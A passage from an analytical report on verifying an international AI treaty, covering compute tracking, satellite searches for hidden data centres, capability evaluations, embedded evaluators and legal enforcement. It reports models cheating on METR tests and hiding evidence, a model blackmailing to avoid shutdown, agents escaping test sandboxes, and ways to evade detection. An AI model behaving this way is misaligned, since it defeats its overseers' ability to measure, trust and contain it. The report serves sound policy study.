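| Limits on links between chips | Equipment that needs minor changes | Joint monitoring of the cables | 1–2 years |
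| Power and network sensors | Suitable measuring technology | Mass production | 1–3 years |
| Secure processor and sealed box | Early designs | Testing by both sides, mass production | 1–3 years |
| Partial re-running | Published methods | Defences against faked records | 1–5 years |
| Trusted data centre | Outline plans | Hardware that both sides trust | 1–6 years |
| New chips with better security | Weaker features on current chips | New designs, replacement of old chips | 2–5 years |

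Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures. They assume worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and call their assumptions "very optimistic". Their figures also date from 2024, when they put the number of high-performance AI chips in the world in the low millions. Koopmanschap and Barten now cite 20.2 million. The two counts may not cover exactly the same chips, but any measure that requires fitting a device to each chip has become a much bigger job.

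Harack and colleagues estimate five years for rules on data-centre computing and a few months for taps. These estimates are compatible because a tap is only one part of a system that also needs a neutral data centre and monitoring of all the hardware. Baker and colleagues give no date. They think each of their technical approaches could work, but expect determined states to get round them until researchers make substantial progress on the open problems.

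Some of these methods have been tried on real hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published in 2026, describes the firm's pilot of a re-running system with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team attacks the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. These are the developers' own accounts, and a rack holds far fewer than 20,000 chips. The published attacks on Lucid's equipment should be the more useful evidence, because the main doubt about all these methods is whether they work against an opponent trying to defeat them.

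### Looking for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of a compute threshold into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that are elsewhere. The eight proposals they compare deal mostly with monitored sites.

They think controlling new chips is manageable, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and production could stop in an emergency. A secret factory would also be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied. If these controls work, B has to search only for chips that A already had when the treaty began.

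Finding hidden clusters is the hardest of the three tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI counts 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. China accounts for 1.12 million of the rest, and smaller companies and unknown owners for 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, and suggest that about a million might remain unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch's survey of individual data centres, which deliberately covered only large ones, located about 15% of the chips.

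Satellite searches don't need A's permission. They rely mainly on spotting cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s use about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, and removing it takes large cooling towers or water-cooled machinery. Such a site may occupy only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious.

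A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled machines as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. This fits the reasoning about cooling, but four misses are not much evidence about small sites, and the sample included none between 3.2 and 10 MW. A detection rate also doesn't count false alarms, which matter a great deal when searching a whole country.

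Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. But the result describes data centres that nobody was trying to hide. They say B could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. They stress that researchers know little about concealment.

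Other methods have similar trouble with small sites:

- *Electricity records.* A data centre draws a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in the world, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. B would need the help of A's power companies, and a site with its own generators would not appear in their records at all.
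- *Aircraft and drones.* They take sharper pictures than satellites, but still only of the outside, and A can refuse to let them in.
- *Signals intelligence.* The characteristic traffic of a training run stays inside the building. A careful operator can disconnect the cluster from the internet.
- *Ground sensors.* Instruments that pick up vibration can help to confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be close to it, so they are little use for a search.

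Whistleblowers and spies don't depend on heat or power, though smaller sites also have fewer employees who could talk.

### Which thresholds a search can support

Given a speed of 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip, we can use the thresholds in the drafts to estimate how large a site B would have to find. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s take to reach each compute total.

| H100s | Approximate power | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
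|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

(MIRI's figure of 7.3 days for 16 chips rests on faster chip speeds. A violator who could match them would need only about 40% of the times shown.)

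A site with 10,000 chips, roughly the smallest that satellites find reliably, can perform 10^25 FLOP in a month. A site a tenth of that size can perform 10^24 in the same time, and satellites may well miss it. Lowering the limit from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would therefore also forbid runs that fit in buildings satellite images can't distinguish from a supermarket.

Violators who train more slowly are harder to detect because they need fewer chips. One chip can perform about 1.26 × 10^22 operations in a year, so reaching the 10^27 ceiling in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal within a year would take about 79,000 chips and 79 MW, well within the range that satellites can detect. The 10^25 cap in the pause-button proposal would take only about 790 chips, and MIRI's 10^24 about 79, fewer than fit into the 12-metre container. Without a treaty, a company that took a year over a run that others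 finish in a month would fall behind. But if everyone else obeys a cap, a slow secret run could still produce the most capable model in the world.

Even the high ceiling depends on the chips being in one place. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that splits 100,000 H100s between 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would use about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would fall below the 10 MW threshold. They expect training across the sites to become feasible, and give the example of a 30% extra cost, which a state could easily afford. If the 30% were added to training time instead, the 20 sites would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 38 days and 10^27 in just over a year.

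Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity, improving by about 1.6 times a year according to Scher and Thiergart. Satellites detect the cooling rather than the chips, so the limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is in practice a limit of 10 MW. After three years at that rate, 10 MW would power about 41,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in a week. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute a dangerous model needs.

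For these reasons Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory onwards and search for secret data centres as a supplement. MIRI's 16-chip rule follows the same logic, and it can work for chips made after the treaty starts. For older chips, B would depend on A's opening declaration and whatever intelligence it could gather. About a million chips might remain unaccounted for, and a violator willing to wait a year would need only 79 of them to break the 10^24 limit.

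## The evaluation layer: capability tests that decide permission

Suppose state B accepts that A's declared run took 6 × 10^25 FLOP and no more. To decide whether A's company may release the model, testers still need to settle which hazards to test for, who runs the tests, how hard to try to make the model succeed, what result counts as a failure, and what the company must do after a failure. A treaty that only requires models to "pass an evaluation" leaves these choices open, and any of them can reverse the outcome.

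### From a list of hazards to a decision

AI companies already keep lists of hazards, and a treaty would probably start from those. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of dangerous ability that the company tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To get on the list, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The measurability requirement is awkward for a treaty, because a danger nobody can yet test for may still be serious. OpenAI keeps several such dangers on a separate research list, including AI that copies itself without permission and AI that underperforms on purpose.

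Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 that laws requiring only transparency are no longer enough. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he wants qualified third parties to test for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other risks. The hazards OpenAI tracked in 2025 did not include loss of control, the main concern of the MIRI agreement.

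The developer usually knows best how to get good performance from its model, but it has little reason to look for a result that would block a release. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal by Merlin Stein and others to divide testing between private auditors and public bodies. Private auditors would run large numbers of routine tests, using the model as a customer would. Public bodies with security clearance would handle critical risks, where testers may need to examine the parameters or train the model further. National law determines how much these public bodies can demand from a company.

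Testers can draw out the model's best performance (elicitation) by improving the prompts, supplying tools, allowing more attempts, or training the model on similar tasks. They also need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, since a refusal may hide an ability. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, received the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

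OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) illustrates why it matters that evaluators keep testing after their first analysis. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two weaknesses that it at first thought no attacker could exploit. It later combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent to create an attack that worked about half the time.

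Scher and Thiergart would like developers to prove that elicitation was sufficient, but they think this may be impossible for very advanced AI. A treaty could more easily prescribe a minimum effort, such as a number of expert hours or a computing budget. That would make tests easier to compare across countries, though a more skilled tester might still find an ability that others missed.

The testers then need a line between passing and failing. Under OpenAI's definitions, a model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. Someone has to turn these definitions into tasks and scores. Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests starting from an experiment that would persuade almost any policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon, and working back to a practical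 test that is still convincing.

A model that fails a capability test may still be permitted. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a sequence in which a developer adds protections once a model crosses a threshold, tests whether they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The final decision may therefore depend more on the safeguard tests than on the capability tests.

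*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers pause when a model fails a test and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. The paper considers four versions, from a voluntary pause under public pressure to a legal duty. In one, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. Between states, this would ease a state's fear that an honest failure would put it behind, but a state already behind could stop the leader by deliberately failing a test.

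### How much a few trials can show

Suppose testers give the imaginary model a dangerous task 100 times and it never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no successes solves

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3%. When none of n trials succeeds, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 trials without a success, and for one in 10,000, about 30,000. That is feasible for short questions, which a computer can mark, but not for tasks that take a model many hours or need human volunteers.

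A 3% success rate can be dangerous too. Someone who made 100 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most in areas like hacking, where attackers can see whether an attempt worked and often lose little if it fails.

The range gets very wide with fewer trials. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at one of the institute's tests. The 95% range for the true rate runs from about 7% to about 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes in ten would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be about as rare. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would have narrowed the range to between 21% and 40%.

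If the treaty failed any model that succeeded in three or more of ten trials, a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail about 7% of the time by chance, and a model with a rate of 30% would pass about 38% of the time. If the developer of the second model could submit three slightly different versions and release whichever passed, the chance of at least one pass would be about 76%. The authority would need to record every submission before the testers know the result, and to set a rule for how often a developer may try again.

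Running more trials reduces random error but doesn't correct for poor elicitation or for tasks that differ from real use. A thousand trials with a bad prompt precisely measure only how the model performs with that prompt. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in the same article that variation increases as testers move from a single model to a system built around it, and then to several AI agents working together.

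### One model with three results

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

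The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
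|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a treaty required a pause above 50 hours. The model would pass comfortably under METR's usual rule but fail if the testers counted cheating as success. Excluding the cheating attempts also puts the estimate above the limit, but the interval is so wide that an official could learn almost nothing from it, partly because METR then has no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

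There is a case for each rule. METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring programming ability, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But breaking into the marking system is a skill that a cybersecurity tester would want to know about. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats. Testers in A and B might therefore find different rates of cheating in the same model, even if both are honest.

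METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This seems a reasonable judgement, but a treaty authority in the same position would rely partly on the developer's own results.

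### Models that recognise a test

Besides holding back an ability, a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well, which makes it look safer than it is.

METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. Its summary doesn't quantify this, so we can't say how much it changed the results. The cheating somewhat reassured METR, because the model misbehaved openly enough for people to notice. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less visible misbehavior, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

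A clean result from a highly capable model could therefore mean that it is well behaved or good at hiding that it isn't. METR doesn't think an ordinary pre-release test can tell these apart, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Tests of behaviour can also be distorted by how testers design and interpret them. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that many tests for "scheming" (secretly acting against the developer's wishes) relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and drew exaggerated conclusions. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional manager's emails, and it threatened to reveal his affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's other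 options until it happened. They defend the method as a way to discover what a model might do. That is a fair aim, but a treaty authority would also want to know how often the model would do it without that pressure.

Testing can also cause harm directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Claude models reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and got into other organisations' systems. A treaty that makes dangerous-capability tests compulsory would need rules about where testers may run them.

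### What a rival state has to verify

Even when testers are trying to measure a model accurately, State B has to consider that State A may want the result to be wrong. Scher and Thiergart point out that outside evaluations currently rely almost entirely on trust that developers aren't working against the testers. Before B can use the score, it needs evidence that A submitted the model it actually uses and that the test ran as A claims.

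Both states also have secrets to protect during the test. If A's parameters leaked, B would have a copy of A's best model. If B's questions leaked, A could train the model to fail those questions without removing the underlying ability.

The main technical proposal uses a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a chip that makes confidential computing possible. A test might go like this:

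1. Both states inspect and approve the test program.
2. A loads its encrypted model into the sealed environment, and B loads its encrypted questions.
3. The chip runs the program, makes a fingerprint of the parameters and of the code that runs the model, and signs it with a private key. Only the agreed results leave the chip.
4. Chips that later serve the model to users produce fingerprints in the same way, and B checks that they match.

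B can also link the tested model to the declared training run. It re-runs the last part of the training, as described earlier, and compares the fingerprint of the resulting parameters with the fingerprint from the test.

Scher and Thiergart regard this as mostly solved in principle and estimate that the proof of identity will take one to four years to make ready for use. The hardware is the difficult part. In 2024 the version on Nvidia's H100 worked only on a single chip, while the hypothetical model is about a terabyte and would need at least 13. AI chips had also not had the years of real-world testing needed to justify confidence in their security, so the doubts about whether they could withstand a determined state apply here too.

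Later trials only partly resolve these doubts. In the UK institute's pilot with Anthropic, both parties wanted the hardware to work. The attacks on Lucid Computing's racks are closer to hostile conditions, but that equipment monitors chips and doesn't run secret tests.

An exact fingerprint may also be too strict. Developers often modify a model between the version that outside testers see and the one customers get. Scher and Thiergart suggest cryptographic audit trails, which record each change and could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. The treaty would then have to say how much change is allowed. (Changes after approval raise the same question again.)

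Security also conflicts with elicitation. A sealed environment is safest when it runs a short program that both sides approved in advance, but good testers improvise. They follow up a strange answer, retrain the model or examine its internal workings, and each new step would need approval from a state that might prefer them to stop. Scher and Thiergart would consider sending inspectors to a jointly trusted data centre, which would give the inspectors more freedom but make it harder to confirm that A brought the right model. They also suggest that the two states might one day build an AI evaluator that both trust to do the testing.

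Simpler checks give weaker evidence. An inspector can observe A's own testers. B can repeat the tests through the public version of the model and compare scores, although safeguards may interfere and small samples don't help much. The same model could easily succeed three times in ten in one set of tests and six times in ten in another. B can also look for signs that A is using a far more capable model than the one it submitted. A large effect on the economy would be hard to hide, but use in AI research or hacking might go unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart also mention stealing the model and testing the copy, but a treaty that depended on this would be in serious trouble.

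### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff. This would provide some of the deep access that METR considers necessary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same access at his company. Later in September, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent outside assessment.

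Arguments since then have mostly been about who controls the results. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Part of the difficulty is real, because information that reveals a model's risks can also be a trade secret.

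Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Newer evaluators get less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's account of chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish.

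OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a limited task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists deception, manipulation and reward hacking among the behaviours those tests should catch.
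- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI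 answered that no standards for this work exist yet, assessors can ask to speak to more people, and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Financial ties raise a separate doubt. Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to be financially independent of the company they assess, but Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company.

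Some evidence suggests that this kind of access helps uncover problems. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outside staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. The staff found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

These arrangements fall well short of what a treaty would need, though. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator, whereas AI companies choose their evaluators and set the terms, and no foreign state takes part. The companies already fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a competitor, and would surely worry more about an official from a rival government.

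B would also need to know the model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds from METR, even from the embedded team. Without it, B can't estimate the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model from its design.

### Safety cases instead of pass marks

A safety case requires the developer to argue that the risk is acceptably low, with evidence for each step, rather than just produce a score as it would for a pass mark. Reviewers could challenge any step of the argument. For the imaginary model, the company might argue that it gives a beginner no real help with a pathogen, and support this with test results and a record of the elicitation. If the tests show that it does help, the company would have to argue that its safeguards prevent misuse and that thieves can't obtain the unprotected parameters.

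OpenAI says its embedded assessments complement its safety cases, and Apollo's assignment shows what part of a safety case might look like. Apollo will check four claims: training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers, demanding tests don't bring out subversion, the model hasn't attempted it during internal use, and people would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt. A low test score is evidence for only the second claim. If the model recognised the test and behaved well, reviewers would still have the training records and the logs of internal use.

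METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* applies a similar structure to whole companies. It assesses whether AI agents have the means and motive to start running without permission, and whether the safeguards give them an opportunity. METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for a product launch, so it also covers models that a company uses only internally.

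A safety case also shifts the burden of proof. If the conditional treaty required an accepted safety case, inconclusive evidence would clearly mean no permission, whereas its present text is unclear on this point. Miotti and Wasil favour this burden, which is common in other high-risk industries. Ideally, they would have developers explain how a system reaches its conclusions, but they accept that nobody can currently do this and that broader risk assessments may have to suffice.

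Outside review can reveal faults that a pass mark would not show. In May 2026 METR (2026) examined the section of an Anthropic risk report about automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument left out ways in which AI research could speed up substantially. The conclusion might still have been true despite these faults.

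The weakness of safety cases is that they require judgement. Reviewers in Washington and Beijing may disagree about whether an argument is good enough, with no number to settle it, and developers have an incentive to select favourable evidence. Scher and Thiergart say that an ideal agreement might make dangerous development depend on international approval of a safety case, but they use compute thresholds as a stand-in because they think AI safety is still too poorly understood. The UK institute has published a sketch of a safety case for offensive cyber abilities, which at least gives reviewers in different countries a common structure to criticise.

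A treaty could use a test score to decide which models need a full safety case. It might let a model proceed if testers had made the required effort and the top of the 95% range for its success rate was below an agreed limit. With a limit of 5%, a model with no successes in 100 trials would qualify. A model with three successes in ten trials would need a safety case. So would a model with none in ten, because its true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

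## The use layer: restrictions enforced by each state at home

Suppose the imaginary model passes its tests and the authority in state A approves its release. The remaining rules cover how people use it.

Some of these rules bind private users. State A makes it a crime to use AI to commit fraud or to get help with a pathogen, and the police look for offenders. Other rules bind the companies that offer AI services, which may have to build in safeguards, turn away certain customers or withdraw a product. A few bind the state itself. For example, its police might not be allowed to use live facial recognition in the street, and its army might have to keep a person in charge of any decision to attack.

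A state has its own reasons to pursue criminals, at least when the victims are its citizens. It may care less about fraudsters who target people in other countries. It also has conflicting incentives when policing its AI companies, because they earn money and compete with foreign ones. When a rule covers its army or spies, the state has to enforce the rule against itself.

### Why a foreign inspector seldom sees a forbidden use

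A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, but a forbidden use can be over in seconds. At two operations for each of its 500 billion parameters, the imaginary model needs about 10^12 FLOP per token. A million fraudulent emails of 300 tokens each would take

10^6 × 300 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^20 FLOP

The 20,000 H100s that trained the model could do this in under 40 seconds. Thirteen of them, about the fewest that can hold the model, would need 16 hours. Chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, so the real times would be longer. The whole fraud uses 1/200,000 of the training compute, and no compute accounting is accurate enough to detect it.

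The chips and the model would also behave the same way if the emails were honest advertisements, and only the text and the sender's purpose would differ.

Reading the text would help, but there would be too much to read even with A's full cooperation. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, one in a million is criminal, and an automatic filter catches 99% of the criminal ones while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 99 criminal conversations and about 100,000 innocent ones. These figures are invented, but any search for a rare offence has this problem. A company can narrow the list by looking at each account's history, but a foreign inspector would have to read about a thousand private conversations to find one real case. Few governments would let a rival's officials do that.

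An international body therefore has to rely mostly on what A's own institutions find.

### What evidence domestic enforcement produces

**Criminal law.** The body can easily check whether A has made a use illegal by reading the statute. Court judgments are better evidence, particularly where a defence lawyer has challenged the facts in public. The number of convictions is hard to interpret. If A reports none, there may have been no crimes, or the police may not have looked.

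**Service licences.** A regulator that licenses AI services has records of the services it licensed, the conditions it set and the applications it refused. B can compare the list of licensed services with those its own people can find online. This works for services offered to the public, but a company that sells privately to a few customers could operate without a licence for a long time before anyone abroad noticed.

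**Customer checks.** Cloud companies, which rent out chips, and model companies, which sell access to a model, can check who their customers are. A cloud company knows who rents 5,000 chips but usually can't see what they compute, while a model company can read the requests but may know the customer only by an email address and a credit card. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the US government moved in November 2026 to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. A cloud company can obey such a rule only if it finds out who ultimately controls each customer, which front companies are set up to hide. The international body could receive totals of refused and suspicious customers and ask for a name in a specific case.

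**Retained logs.** Logs record who used a service, when, and sometimes what they asked. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep theirs for at least six months. The EU's AI Act sets the same minimum for systems it classes as high-risk, although those duties will not apply before December 2027. Logs are most useful after something has happened, when B can ask A to search for a particular account. Companies could send the international body a daily fingerprint of their logs, like the fingerprints of model parameters described earlier, which would make later tampering detectable without revealing anything about users. But a fingerprint can't show that the log was complete when the fingerprint was made, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home may leave no log with any company.

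**Incident reports.** A 2025 California law required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. It also called for anonymised annual summaries, which a national authority could share without identifying any company. The totals can mislead, because the country with the most reported incidents may simply have the best reporting system. The alert system that the United States and China are discussing would carry similar reports between the two governments.

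**Whistleblower protection** is the domestic instrument most likely to expose a government's own violations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel through which people who work with AI providers can report possible violations. The California law protects certain employees who report dangers to public authorities. Neither was designed for an official who wants to tell a foreign body about a secret programme, and doing so would be a serious crime in most countries. A treaty would have to permit such disclosures, and each state would have to write the exception into its secrecy laws. Governments will probably resist this more than anything else on the list.

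### The EU's prohibited practices

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a working model because 27 states enforce the same list of banned uses. Article 5 originally banned eight practices, including AI that manipulates people in harmful ways, social scoring (rating people in ways that lead to unfair treatment), and most live facial recognition by police in public places. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but authorities could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

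According to the European Commission, enforcement is now divided among the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, handles AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, and national authorities handle other systems. If a Belgian firm built a social scoring system on an American company's model, the case would go to a Belgian authority, but the AI Office would handle it if the American company offered the system itself.

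The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €700 million.

On 2 December 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the act applies separate tests to suppliers and users. Suppliers break the rule if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get it without significant technical changes and the supplier lacks adequate safeguards. Users break it only if they deliberately use the system to make such material.

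The rule on suppliers is much easier to check from outside than the rule on users. A tester can buy access, try a hundred prompts and record how many produce a forbidden image. The police need a complaint or access to a user's account to catch that user. This suggests that a treaty should, where possible, write its use rules as requirements for what companies' products must refuse to do. State B could then test State A's public services from its own territory, though it would still learn nothing about systems that A's companies or agencies do not release.

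The enforcement record is thin so far. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose models on 29 August 2026. The requests concerned safety, security, copyright and training data, which come under other parts of the act. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about "nudification" apps on the first day of the new bans, but under the Digital Services Act. Neither account mentions a fine for a prohibited practice. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, so the lack of reported fines doesn't tell us much about whether companies are obeying.

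The delays in the member states are more worrying. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. A week before the deadline some had still not formally done so, as Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, found. In late November 2026, nearly sixteen months after it, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban on intimate images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). These states belong to a union with a common court and a Commission that can sue them. A treaty between rivals would have neither, and should probably expect longer delays. (Whether an authority is any good once it exists is a separate question.)

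Article 5 also shows that governments can agree to report their own use of AI. When the exceptions to the facial recognition ban apply, police normally need permission from a court or an independent authority. They must notify regulators of each use, and the regulators report to the Commission every year. But the act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and each member state decides how far regulators may fine its public bodies.

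### China's checks before launch

China imposes more of its requirements before a service opens. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. If the company later finds customers using the service illegally, it must warn or suspend them, keep records and report them.

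A technical document of February 2024 describes the assessment. The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. By the method used earlier for capability tests, 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 put the true rate between about 88% and 92%. That is fairly precise, but many of the questions concern political content, discrimination and commercial rights, so a pass is little evidence of how the model handles pathogens or cyberattacks.

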